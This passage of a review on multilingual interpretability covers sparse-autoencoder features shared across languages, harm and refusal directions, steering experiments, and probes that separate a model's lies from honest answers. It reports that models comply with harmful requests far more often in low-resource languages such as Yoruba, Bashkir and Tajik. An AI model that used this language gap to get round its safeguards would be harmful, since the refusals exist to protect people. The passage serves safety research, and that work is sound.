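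The lists for different concepts overlapped much less, with 13.9% of features shared on average, so they didn't just contain the same all-purpose features. Singular number and masculine gender were among the exceptions, sharing 40.6% of their features, which makes sense because many languages mark both in a single word or ending. Concepts that usually occur together can evidently be hard to separate in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

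A probe is the researchers' own classifier, so these results don't show that the model relies on the features. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore had Llama-3-8B translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they held one multilingual feature at an artificial value. This often changed present tense to past or singular to plural, and usually left other grammatical properties alone. But for some concepts, changing a single feature often failed. The strength needed varied with the concept and the language, and some interventions produced nonsense. Some features with a large effect on a probe also had no similar effect on what the model wrote.

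### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Brinkmann and colleagues looked at one layer, while *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a computation through all the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model. Its 30 million features come from a cross-layer transcoder, not an SAE, and the researchers use the transcoder to graph which features influence others.

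They gave the model three prompts with the same meaning in English, French and Chinese. Each asked for the opposite of "small" and ended with an opening quotation mark. The graphs for the three prompts were very similar:

1. On the word "small", "petit" or "小", early features respond to its meaning as a size. In French, the early layers also have to assemble "contraire" from several tokens.
2. Other early features respond to the language of the prompt. Some of them, for example, fire on an opening quotation mark in French text.
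3. In the middle layers, features for antonyms become active on the last token.
4. The antonym features change how the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, draws on the earlier words. This helps to turn "small" into "large". The tracing method can't follow this step in detail.
5. Multilingual features for "large" combine with the language features, and the model outputs the word in the language of the prompt.

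The multilingual parts of these graphs contain 27 features, and 20 of them were active on all three prompts. Only 10 had enough influence on the answer to stay in the simplified graph for every language. The three languages therefore overlapped more in which features were active than in which features determined the answer.

The researchers tested this account by swapping features. They first replaced the antonym features in each language with synonym features from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. They used an unnatural strength, six times the features' activation in the English prompt, although the answer changed at about four times in all three languages. Next they replaced the features for small size with features for heat, also from English, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Finally, they replaced the early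 features for one language with those for another, which changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning.

The swaps are better evidence than any overlap score, because features found in English had the same effect in Chinese. However, they cover only one small antonym task. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated the antonym task in Llama 3.1 8B, using individual neurons instead of transcoder features. It found tens of neurons for the concept, in the early and middle layers, and hundreds for the language, many of them in the final layers.

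Lindsey and colleagues also tested how general the pattern was by comparing paragraphs on many topics with their French and Chinese translations. They counted a feature as active if it fired anywhere in the text. Compared with unrelated paragraphs, the translations shared many features in the middle layers and few in the first and last. According to Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does. The difference between the models was especially large for language pairs with different writing systems, such as English and Chinese. Anthropic concludes that sharing increases with scale, but comparing two models provides only weak evidence for a trend.

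Six months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined a possible flaw in this measurement. The overlap scores rose with the length of the text, which could have been an artefact, because a longer text gives every feature more chances to fire, including features unrelated to its meaning. To test this, the researchers compared only the first sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, and then only the last sentences. The last sentences usually overlapped more than the first when the paragraphs matched, and less when they were unrelated. Sentences don't get longer towards the end of a paragraph, so length alone can't explain either result. The model seems to build up a more specific representation as it reads, which the two languages share. Anthropic presents this result as preliminary.

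### Whether the shared features are really English

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the multilingual features for "large" connect more directly to the English words than to words in other languages, and Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output. The "multilingual" features might therefore be English features that text in other languages also activates.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, could test this because they trained their own models. They used English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and varied the share of English in the training text from 90% down to 20%. They also trained a model on equal parts of the other four languages with no English at all. Then they trained cross-layer transcoders on the models and scored each feature by how evenly it fired across languages. If $p_l$ is the share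 of a feature's active passages that are in language $l$, the score is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{l} p_l \log p_l$$

rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature that fires in only one language scores 0, and one that fires equally often in all of them scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end, whatever the share of English in their training data. The model trained without English had the same pattern, with its peak in layers 5 and 6. A much smaller four-layer model did not, which suggests that the pattern only develops in models with enough layers.

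English isn't necessary for languages to share features in the middle layers, but it affects what they share. As the proportion of English in the training text grew, the overlap between the features of other languages and those of English rose from 77% to 84%. Harrasse and colleagues describe English as a point of convergence. They also call the shared space a property of the architecture, which is a strong claim to base on small models. The largest has about 178 million parameters, though they found a similar pattern in Llama-3.2-1B. In a large model trained mostly on English, the shared concepts may still follow English distinctions, as Brinkmann and colleagues expect.

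The entropy score is based only on how often a feature fires in each language, not on what it fires on, so a feature for commas would score close to 1. Harrasse and colleagues partly make up for this weakness by tracing how the models complete particular sentences, and they also found multilingual groups of features in the middle layers this way.

### Features that belong to one language

SAEs also contain features specific to one language. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for them in two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. They took each feature's average activation on text in one language and subtracted its average on nine others. For most languages, one or two features stood out. When they removed a language's top two features from the model's activations, the model's predictions became much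 worse in that language and changed little in the others.

These features respond to the surrounding text as well as to a word's spelling. Deng and colleagues placed French and Korean nouns at the end of Spanish sentences. The Spanish features were more active on these nouns than when the nouns stood alone, and the French and Korean features were less active.

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, counted 540 language-specific features among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B. Most were in the middle to late layers, whereas features that responded to at least nine of the 15 languages tested were mostly in the early to middle layers. The count may understate how many features are language-specific, because a feature had to fire on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in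 its language. This would exclude, for example, a feature for an uncommon idea that fired only in Korean.

A model can have both language-specific features and features for concepts shared across languages. To answer a Chinese question in Chinese, it has to represent the language as well as the content.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, worked out which of these two kinds of information takes effect first. They found sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. Then they copied the residual stream at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing run, one layer at a time. As controls, they copied in the state from a different sentence and the average state over many sentences.

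In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying in a state from a successful translation into English made the model switch to English at layers 15 and 16. A state from the wrong sentence did this just as well, so at that point the copied state was supplying a language and no particular content. At layer 17 the sentence began to matter. In pairs such as Kashmiri to English and Hindi to English, where the target language is the same, the matching state improved the translation slightly and a state from another sentence made it worse. For closely related target languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish, the choice between them took effect only around layer 24. Two other models showed the same order:

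| Model | Layers | English default | Content | Target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The result at layer 17 is further evidence of sharing, because the model could use content from a Hindi prompt while translating from Kashmiri. The translations improved by only 1.8 points on a scale that measures overlap with a reference translation. At the same layer, accuracy on a reading-comprehension test rose much more, from 22% to 71%. But that test was multiple-choice, so the copied state may have contained little more than the letter of the right answer.

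Qian and Scherrer also tried to produce the switch to English with SAE features. Copying in the whole state put 76% to 97% of Gemma's outputs into English. Adding and removing the relevant features left the figure at 0% to 5%, the same as with no intervention, even though the SAEs reconstructed the model's activity well. An SAE can therefore miss a signal that strongly affects the output, and the overlap scores cover only what the SAE has captured.

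### How split features and English labels distort the picture

Dictionary size affects the apparent amount of sharing, because larger dictionaries split concepts into several features, as those for Claude 3 Sonnet did with San Francisco. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) calls this feature splitting and gives the example of a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that splits into three in a larger dictionary.

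If a feature splits by language, sharing seems to disappear. In the example above, the English and Russian sentences shared features 3, 4 and 5. Suppose a larger dictionary replaces feature 3 with separate English and Russian versions. The lists now share two features out of eight, and the index falls from 0.43 to 0.25, although nothing in the model has changed. Splitting by subject can have the opposite effect. If feature 3 becomes two narrower features that both fire on both sentences, the lists share four features out of eight and the index rises to 0.5.

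Feature absorption can also hide sharing. For example, a general feature for plurals may stay off in one language because the dictionary has a separate plural feature for that language. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found higher rates of absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries, and *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that absorption and feature splitting both get worse as dictionaries grow. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change that fits one set of features to five languages, warns that a shared mechanism can look language-specific when training divides it among several features.

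Karne repeated the overlap measurements with a dictionary 16 times larger to check how much dictionary size matters. All the scores fell, which Karne attributes to fewer features firing, but the order of the comparisons and the pattern across layers stayed nearly the same. A score of 0.39 from one dictionary therefore can't be compared with a score from another. The difference between matching and unrelated sentences within one dictionary is more reliable.

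A feature that fits its label in English may also fail to fire on the same content in another language or script. Karne selected features that had content-describing labels and fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. Karne then tested them on other versions of the same sentence. At layer 53 of 62, the features failed to fire on 7% of English paraphrases, 15% of Russian originals, 26% of Serbian versions in Latin script and 35% in Cyrillic. One feature labelled "political leaders" fired on a sentence about a leader's advice to developing countries in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. The failure rates rise as the likely amount of training text in each form falls.

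These figures probably overstate the difference between languages, because Karne selected the features for firing in English and Russian. Some of the failures are also due to the label. When Karne inspected 60 failures by hand, the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. A related feature may also have fired instead, but Karne didn't check for this. Still, a reader can't tell from an English label that the feature is less reliable in Serbian.

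Interventions are less exposed to both problems. When features from an English prompt change the answer to a Chinese one, the result doesn't depend on the features' labels or the size of the dictionary. The swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the steered translations in Llama-3-8B agree with the overlap counts from several model families. There is good evidence that languages share features for ordinary concepts such as size, number and tense, mostly in the middle layers. None of these experiments singled out a feature for deception or any other harm. Karne mentions a "deception" feature that works mainly in English, but only as a hypothetical example.

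## Harm features and refusal across languages

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, looked for SAE features connected with harm in eight languages (English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi) and measured how many of these features the languages share. They studied instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They trained an SAE for every layer of Llama and Qwen and used the public Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma.

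### What the "harm features" predict

The prompts came from TechHazardQA, a set of 7,745 potentially harmful or unethical English questions about technology. Upadhyaya and Sikdar machine-translated the questions and had each model answer them. Three other language models then voted on whether each answer was harmful. Refusals and incoherent or repetitive answers counted as harmless.

Next, the researchers recorded each feature's value on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, and measured how well it predicted the verdict on the answer. They used mutual information, which for a feature $s_i$ and a verdict $y$ is

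$$\mathrm{MI}(s_i, y) = \sum_{s_i} \sum_{y} p(s_i, y) \log \frac{p(s_i, y)}{p(s_i)\,p(y)}$$

Suppose a model gives 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers, and a feature is on before 40 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones. The mutual information between the feature and the kind of answer is 0.28 bits. A perfect predictor would score 1 bit, and a feature that was on equally often before both kinds of answer would score 0. A feature with the opposite pattern (10 and 40) would also score 0.28, so the researchers added a sign to show which kind of answer goes with higher values. In each language and layer, they called the five best predictors of harmful answers "harm features" and the five best predictors of harmless answers "harmless features".

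A harm feature in this study therefore predicts that the model is about to give a harmful answer, and it need not respond to harm in the question. Since every question is at least potentially harmful, a feature that fired equally on all of them would score zero, even if it detected harm well. A feature that fired most strongly on the most blatant requests might be listed among the harmless features, because a model is more likely to refuse those requests. We can't tell from either list whether a feature tracks wrongdoing or only a topic.

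The same question can also get a harmful answer in one language but not in the other. On a second set of prompts, Llama gave harmful answers to 12% in English and 29% in Chinese. If the English and Chinese lists differ, it may be partly because different questions led to harmful answers, even if the model represents each question the same way in both languages.

### How many features the languages share

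With five features on each list, one shared feature gives a Jaccard index of 0.11, two give 0.25, three give 0.43 and four give 0.67. The published scores are averages over the layers in the early, middle or late third of each model. Two random lists would almost never share a feature, since even the smallest dictionary has 16,384 features.

In the early layers, the overlap between any two languages was at most 0.096, or less than one shared feature on average. This is weak evidence about how harm is represented, because almost no early feature predicted the verdict, and the top five there may be close to arbitrary. The best predictors were mostly in the late layers, though Llama had a few in the middle layers for English, German and Vietnamese.

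Overlap rose sharply in the middle layers. Gemma's harmless features for German and Chinese reached 0.429, which corresponds to three shared features out of five. Upadhyaya and Sikdar describe a middle-layer peak as their general finding, but it holds only for Llama and Gemma. In Qwen, the languages shared most in the late layers, where the three models differ greatly:

| Model | Harm features, late layers | Harmless features, late layers | Any pair with English, late layers |
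|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | At most 0.081 | 0.144 (Hindi and Indonesian) | At most 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.515 (Arabic and Russian) | 0.598 (Indonesian and Vietnamese) | At most 0.125 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.299 (Indonesian and Chinese) | Near zero for most pairs | At most 0.042 |

The pairs named in the table have high overlap. In Llama and Qwen, harmless features are shared across languages more than harm features are, while the reverse is true in Gemma's late layers. Upadhyaya and Sikdar conclude that in Llama and Qwen, refusal should be harder to transfer between languages than harm detection, but their overlap figures for those two models suggest the opposite.

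Qwen's dictionaries are the largest of the three, with 114,688 features per layer, so feature splitting in larger dictionaries doesn't explain why Qwen shares so much more. The isolation of English is also surprising, since Harrasse and colleagues found that other languages converge on English features. The verdicts may partly explain this isolation, because if a model answers harmfully less often in English, the English lists come from a smaller and different set of failures.

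### Changing the features changed the language

Upadhyaya and Sikdar also tested whether the features affect the answers, by changing the features while the model wrote its first 100 tokens. When they switched off the five harm features for Hindi, the rate of harmful answers fell from 27% to 8% in Llama, from 51% to 20% in Qwen and from 11% to 8% in Gemma. In Llama and Qwen, much of the output was also no longer in Hindi.

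They had expected this side effect from the geometry. For each harm feature, they found the most similar decoder direction among the five features that best identified the language, then averaged these cosine similarities across the harm features. The average for Hindi was 0.52 in Llama and 0.54 in Qwen, but only 0.04 in Gemma, where the output stayed in Hindi. In Llama and Qwen, where the output slipped out of Hindi, the harm features point partly in the same direction as the Hindi features.

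Some of the improvement may come from answers becoming incoherent rather than safe, because the judges counted incoherent answers as harmless and the study doesn't separate the two. After the intervention, only 76% of Llama's Hindi answers and 79% of Qwen's got the top score for fluency.

For Vietnamese prompts, the researchers switched off the Vietnamese harmless features at layer 19 and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. They then measured what share of the lines in each answer was still in Vietnamese.

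| Model | Cosine between Vietnamese and Chinese features | Harmful answers | Fall in share of Vietnamese lines | Answers with top fluency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.028 | 26.5% to 20.1% | 0.4 points | 98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.223 | 9.7% to 7.9% | 5.1 points | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.809 | 19.6% to 15.6% | 61.3 points | 64% |

Qwen mostly stopped answering in Vietnamese after the swap, even though its features for the two languages were the most alike. Those features were also closely aligned at that layer with the features for their own languages, so the swap brought in a good deal of Chinese. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar repeated it with features chosen to be nearly perpendicular to the language features, the share of Vietnamese changed by only about one percentage point. Harmful answers also fell less, from 19.6% to 17.2%.

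In Qwen, at least, some of the features that best predict harmful answers also carry information about the language. A high overlap score between two languages is therefore not enough to show that a feature represents only harm.

### Harm and refusal in a mixture-of-experts model

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, got very different results using whole directions instead of SAE features. They studied Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major languages of India. It is a mixture-of-experts model in which most layers contain 128 sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only six of them.

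One study used 100 pairs of prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, each pair matching a malicious request with a benign one, to compute a harmfulness direction for each language. At layer 11 of 19, the directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between any two Indian languages and about 0.90 between English and an Indian language. These are angles of roughly 18 and 26 degrees, which is very close for vectors with thousands of dimensions.

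Layer 11 is also where the prompt's language is hardest to identify from the model's activations. A probe identified the language correctly 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18 (chance is 17%). This agrees with the earlier evidence that languages share representations most in a model's middle layers.

The shared direction may still depend heavily on English. Decoding the mid-layer activity as though it were the model's output yields English words such as "unfortunately" and "harmful" by layer 9, even for prompts in Indian languages. The English direction was also longer, at 37.4 against 22 to 25 for the others, so harmful and benign prompts were further apart in English. Kompella and Mahajan argue that the model's weaker safety in Indian languages is not due to a failure to detect harm. The angles between the directions support this, but the lengths suggest that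 the model detects harm less strongly in those languages.

The researchers then computed a second direction from the difference in activity between answers where the model refused and answers where it complied. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer, with an average cosine of no more than 0.10, which is roughly what one would expect of two unrelated directions in such a large space. This suggests that refusal is not simply a stronger response to harm. Part of the difference may come from where the researchers measured, since they took the harmfulness direction from the prompt and the refusal difference from the point where the model gives its verdict.

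The harmfulness direction nevertheless affects refusal. When Kompella and Mahajan added it at layer 10 at every step of the answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of the benign ones. With a random direction of the same size, the model refused about 13% of the harmful requests. When the harmfulness direction was added in a single pass, the increase in refusal words faded within about two layers. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that a refusal builds up over the course of the answer.

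Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) had already drawn a similar distinction in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Steering a model along a harmfulness direction could make it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along a refusal direction tended to make it refuse without reversing its judgement of whether the instruction was harmful.

A model may detect the danger in a Bengali question and still answer it, or refuse for some other reason, so its behaviour may not show whether it recognised the harm. Upadhyaya and Sikdar defined their features by the model's answers, so the features may reflect the later, refusal-related process more than the recognition of harm.

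In Sarvam-30B, that later process was shared much less across languages. Kompella and Mahajan identified the ten experts in each layer whose use correlated most strongly with harmful prompts. The overlap between the English list and the Indian-language lists fell from 0.43 at layer 11 to 0.03 at layer 18, about the level expected by chance. The same decline appeared in a second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The other experiments on the harmfulness direction cover only Sarvam-30B, which reasons at length before it answers, and this may affect how it refuses.

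### How directions can align when few features overlap

A cosine of 0.90 in one study and an overlap below 0.1 in another could both be correct, even if they came from the same model and the same set of prompts. In fact, the studies used different models and languages. The Sarvam-30B study compared harmful with benign prompts, while the SAE study compared harmful with harmless answers.

If an SAE reconstructs the model's activity well, the harmfulness direction for a language $\ell$ is approximately a sum over all the features in the dictionary:

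$$\mathbf{d}_\ell \approx \sum_i \Delta f_i^{(\ell)}\, W_i^{dec}$$

Here $\Delta f_i^{(\ell)}$ is how much the average strength of feature $i$ rises from harmless to harmful prompts in that language, and $W_i^{dec}$ is the feature's decoder direction. The cosine between two languages depends on every term of this sum, while a top-five list includes only the five highest-ranked features.

Suppose 100 features each rise by 1 on harmful prompts in both English and Hindi. Five more features rise by 2 in English only, and another five in Hindi only. If all the decoder directions are at right angles, the dot product of the two harmfulness directions is 100, and each has a squared length of 100 + 5 × 4 = 120. Their cosine is 100/120, or 0.83. But the five features that rise most in English are all different from the five that rise most in Hindi, so the Jaccard index of the two lists is 0.

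Feature splitting can have the same effect, since near-duplicate English and Hindi features contribute almost the same thing to the sum. Such pairs would have high cosines between their decoder directions. In late-layer Llama, the cosines between harm features were also low (at most 0.166), so near-duplicates among the top five can't be the whole explanation there.

Subtracting one average from the other also helps the whole directions agree across languages. Both averages for Hindi come from Hindi prompts, so most of what marks the text as Hindi cancels out. Picking features by how well they predict an answer removes less of the language signal, as the swaps in Qwen showed.

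A high cosine similarity between the harmfulness directions for two languages is good evidence that a model treats harmful prompts similarly in both languages on average, but it doesn't show that any single feature responds to harm in both.

### Whether refusal directions carry over

Most cross-lingual safety work is about refusal directions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, machine-translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages, including German, Chinese, Thai and Yoruba. For each language, they computed harmfulness directions at many layers and token positions, and used the one that most influenced refusal as the refusal direction.

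A direction computed from English prompts influenced refusal in all the other languages across several model families, as did directions from German, Chinese and Thai. When the researchers strengthened the English direction in Gemma-2-9B, the model stopped complying with harmful requests in most languages. The exception was Yoruba, where compliance fell only from 58% to 28%. The directions were also roughly parallel at the layers the researchers took them from.

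Models still refused less reliably in some languages than in others. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 29% in Korean and 83% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in how well the model separates harmful from harmless prompts. They measured this with the silhouette score, which has a maximum of 1 and compares each prompt's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. In Llama, English scored 0.50, while German, Thai and Chinese scored between 0.22 and 0.24. The harmful prompts that the model failed to refuse lay between the two groups.

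Two languages can therefore have parallel directions while the model separates harmful from harmless prompts along them much less cleanly in one language than in the other. However, the silhouette score is an imperfect measure of this separation. Yoruba scored 0.32 in Llama, higher than German, although Llama refuses harmful prompts far more reliably in German. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's score to its harmful prompts forming a compact group that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones.

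Yoruba was the only language in the study with very few resources for training models. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and repeated the measurements on Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik.

Compliance in Bashkir and Tajik was already so high that a direction could seem to work there without changing anything. Ivanova therefore measured each direction's effect as a fraction of the largest change still possible, from 0 for no effect to 1 for the full change. The English and Belarusian directions mostly scored between 0.56 and 1, although the Belarusian one scored only 0.13 on Bashkir. The Bashkir direction scored 0.01 on English, and neither the Bashkir nor the Tajik direction had a clear effect even on its own language.

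Transfer thus depends on the language that supplies the direction. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses do not reliably influence refusal in any language. That conclusion is a little too strong, because compliance in Belarusian rose from 25% to 72% with the Tajik direction, a score of about 0.63 on the same scale.

The weak directions may also simply be noisy because they were estimated from few prompts. Ivanova's procedure, adopted from Wang and colleagues, discards harmful prompts that the model does not lean towards refusing. In a language where the model complies about nine times out of ten, few prompts remain to represent refusal.

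Comparing directions at only one layer can miss a resemblance at other layers. At layer 30, where Ivanova took the English direction, the Bashkir and English directions were almost exactly perpendicular (cosine about −0.01), but they were more alike around layers 35 to 40. The Tajik direction resembled the English one most around layers 20 to 25. Ivanova tested only one model. She checked the machine translations by hand, but relied on Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than native knowledge of the three languages.

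Research on individual neurons supports a similar conclusion. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, found that English and other languages share only a small part of the connected neurons involved in refusal, and that models refuse more reliably in languages that share more of these neurons with English.

### Literal and culturally adapted prompts

All these multilingual prompts are translations from English, so they keep the assumptions and phrasing of the originals. People who write in Hausa or Twi may express the same intention quite differently. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes a difference in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They translated a public set of harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations, then rewrote each one to fit the local language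 and culture while keeping the harmful intent.

The researchers computed a harmfulness direction from English prompts, $\mathbf{r}^{en}$, and a corresponding one for each language and type of prompt, $\mathbf{r}^{\ell}$. Then they calculated how much of the English direction reappears in the other language:

$$\text{retained component} = \frac{\mathbf{r}^{en} \cdot \mathbf{r}^{\ell}}{\mathbf{r}^{en} \cdot \mathbf{r}^{en}} \times 100\%$$

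This percentage depends on the directions' relative lengths as well as the angle between them. For literal Swahili prompts in Llama, the cosine was 0.46 but the retained component was 27%, because the Swahili direction was about 0.6 times as long as the English one.

That was by far the highest result. At layer 16, the retained component was below 10% for every other combination of language and model in the study's tables, which cover Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5. It was often negative, which means harmful prompts moved slightly away from the English direction. Even Swahili was negative in the other two models, at about −7% in Mistral and −1% in Qwen for literal prompts.

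Adapting the prompts culturally made little difference. In each language, the directions from literal and adapted prompts had a cosine similarity between 0.95 and 0.996. For Swahili in Llama, the retained component was 27.3% with literal prompts and 27.7% with adapted ones. Hausa prompts matched the English direction slightly less after adaptation, while Amharic prompts in Qwen matched it slightly more. The loss therefore seems to come mainly from the change of language and much less from local idiom.

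The high cosine between literal and adapted prompts needs some caution because Oppong and colleagues subtracted the same average over safe prompts from both. If those safe prompts differed from the harmful ones in length, style or subject, both directions would include that difference, which would raise their cosine whether or not the model had recognized the same harm.

Oppong and colleagues interpret their results as the models failing to connect a prompt's meaning with their safety mechanisms. They cite a case where Mistral complied with a harmful request in fluent Swahili, so it had evidently understood the request. But the models also had serious trouble with the languages themselves, and a model that barely understands a Twi prompt can't be expected to represent its harmfulness. The models repeated prompts, switched languages and produced corrupted Amharic script. Oppong and colleagues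 also acknowledge that the way the models break up Amharic words probably distorts the measurements.

The contrast with Sarvam-30B fits this explanation. Its developers built it for Indian languages, and its harmfulness directions for different languages were almost parallel. The comparison is loose because the studies used different prompts, models and layers. Still, together with Ivanova's results, it suggests that a model represents harm similarly in two languages only if it has learned both reasonably well.

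### Lies and truth in other languages

Deception has been tested much less across languages than harmful requests, and the existing tests use probes or the models' answers instead of SAE features. In the most direct test, Nyoma (2026, *Rift*) trained a probe on English examples of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, lying about capital cities. Without further training, the probe separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, with an AUROC of 1.000 in each language.

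The probe's perfect score in four languages may not show a shared representation of lying, because the lies and the honest answers came from different kinds of prompts. Nyoma obtained the lies by asking the model to play a fiction game in which it had to give wrong answers, and the honest answers by asking short, direct questions. The probe may have learned to recognize a request to play a game, which a multilingual model would probably represent similarly in all five languages. Nyoma still got 1.000 after padding the honest prompts to the same length as the others, which rules out prompt length as the explanation but not the game.

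Nyoma also elicited lies with a bluffing game, in separate experiments across model families. Probes trained on one kind of lie and tested on the other in a different model family had an average AUROC of 0.82, so they picked up something more general than a single template. That test did not cross languages. A better cross-lingual test would also include honest answers given inside the fiction game. Adding the lying direction to the model's activations did not make it tell coherent lies in any of eight attempts.

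There is more evidence about truthfulness, though much of it concerns models' outputs. *Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) used a truthfulness test professionally translated from English into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. Models did best in English and worst in Basque, but the differences were smaller than the researchers had expected. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) scores claims by the likelihood a model assigns them under factual and non-factual conditions. This method works reliably in English but much less well in languages with fewer resources.

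Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, gave eight models 1,500 claims, half true and half false, in eight languages. Probes trained on the models' internal activity to tell true claims from false ones had an average AUROC of 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other languages, compared with 0.870 and 0.823 for the models' own verdicts. The gap was largest for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on Arabic claims, where its verdicts were close to guessing, at 0.523, while a probe reached 0.871.

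Because the researchers fitted a separate probe for each language, these scores don't show that the same direction represents truth in all of them. Their other results suggest that it often doesn't. They found the rotation and shift that best aligned a model's activity on claims in one language with its activity on the same claims in English, then applied them at up to three layers while the model judged new claims. The models' average score outside English rose from 0.823 to 0.859. A rotation can't add information, so the models must already have had information about truth in a form they weren't fully using. When the researchers shuffled the pairs of claims before fitting the rotation and shift, the models did much worse than with no correction.

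A probe for true and false claims also doesn't detect lying, because people can sincerely repeat a false claim or deceive someone with a true one. Ahmad and colleagues used claims that paired real subjects with right or wrong facts, and none involved anyone trying to mislead.

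## Does the shared signal track harm or only its topic?

Suppose a model has two features for deception, one that responds to the topic and one that responds to wrongful deception. A researcher tests both on a dictionary definition of deceit, a newspaper column condemning swindlers, a story about a man who sells a flat he doesn't own, and a story about friends who lie to keep a birthday party secret. Each is presented in English, Korean and Swahili, and as a picture (for the definition, a photograph of the dictionary page). This table gives invented response strengths in the order English, Korean, Swahili, picture.

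| Content | Topic feature | Wrongdoing feature |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Condemnation | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Fraud | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Surprise party | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Both features are perfectly shared, in that each one's strengths in any two forms have a correlation of 1.0 across the four contents. Testing a fourth language would only add another identical number to each cell.

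The features differ only in how they respond to the four contents. Within any one form, the wrongdoing feature separates the fraud from the three harmless contents with an AUROC of 1.0. The topic feature scores 0.67 because it fires more strongly on the fraud than on the definition and the party, but not more strongly than on the condemnation. Both features would have scored 1.0 if the researcher had instead compared the fraud with a soup recipe, on which neither fires.

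Each harmless example rules out a different explanation. The definition tests for a feature that responds to the word or the subject, the condemnation for one that responds to moral disapproval, and the party for one that responds to any deception, right or wrong. A feature of this last kind that fired at 5 on both the fraud and the party and at 0 on the rest would score 0.83. The party alone isn't enough, because the topic feature also fires more strongly on the fraud than on the party.

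Easy negatives are harmless examples unrelated to the harmful ones, like the recipe, while hard negatives are harmless examples that resemble them. The main cross-language tests of harm use one kind or the other, and they test probes and directions, not SAE features.

### Refusal and harmfulness in 23 languages

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (June 2026), Aziz, Hanif and Koto investigated whether models that answer harmful requests in languages with little training text fail to detect the harm, or detect it and comply anyway. They took the translated prompts from Wang, Wang and colleagues' study of refusal directions and extended them to 23 languages. They sorted the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web. Ten were high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer,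 Sinhala and Yoruba).

The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that each model refused.

| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 |

The models refused only about 10% of harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, so their refusals were not random. Qwen in Amharic was an exception, refusing 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones.

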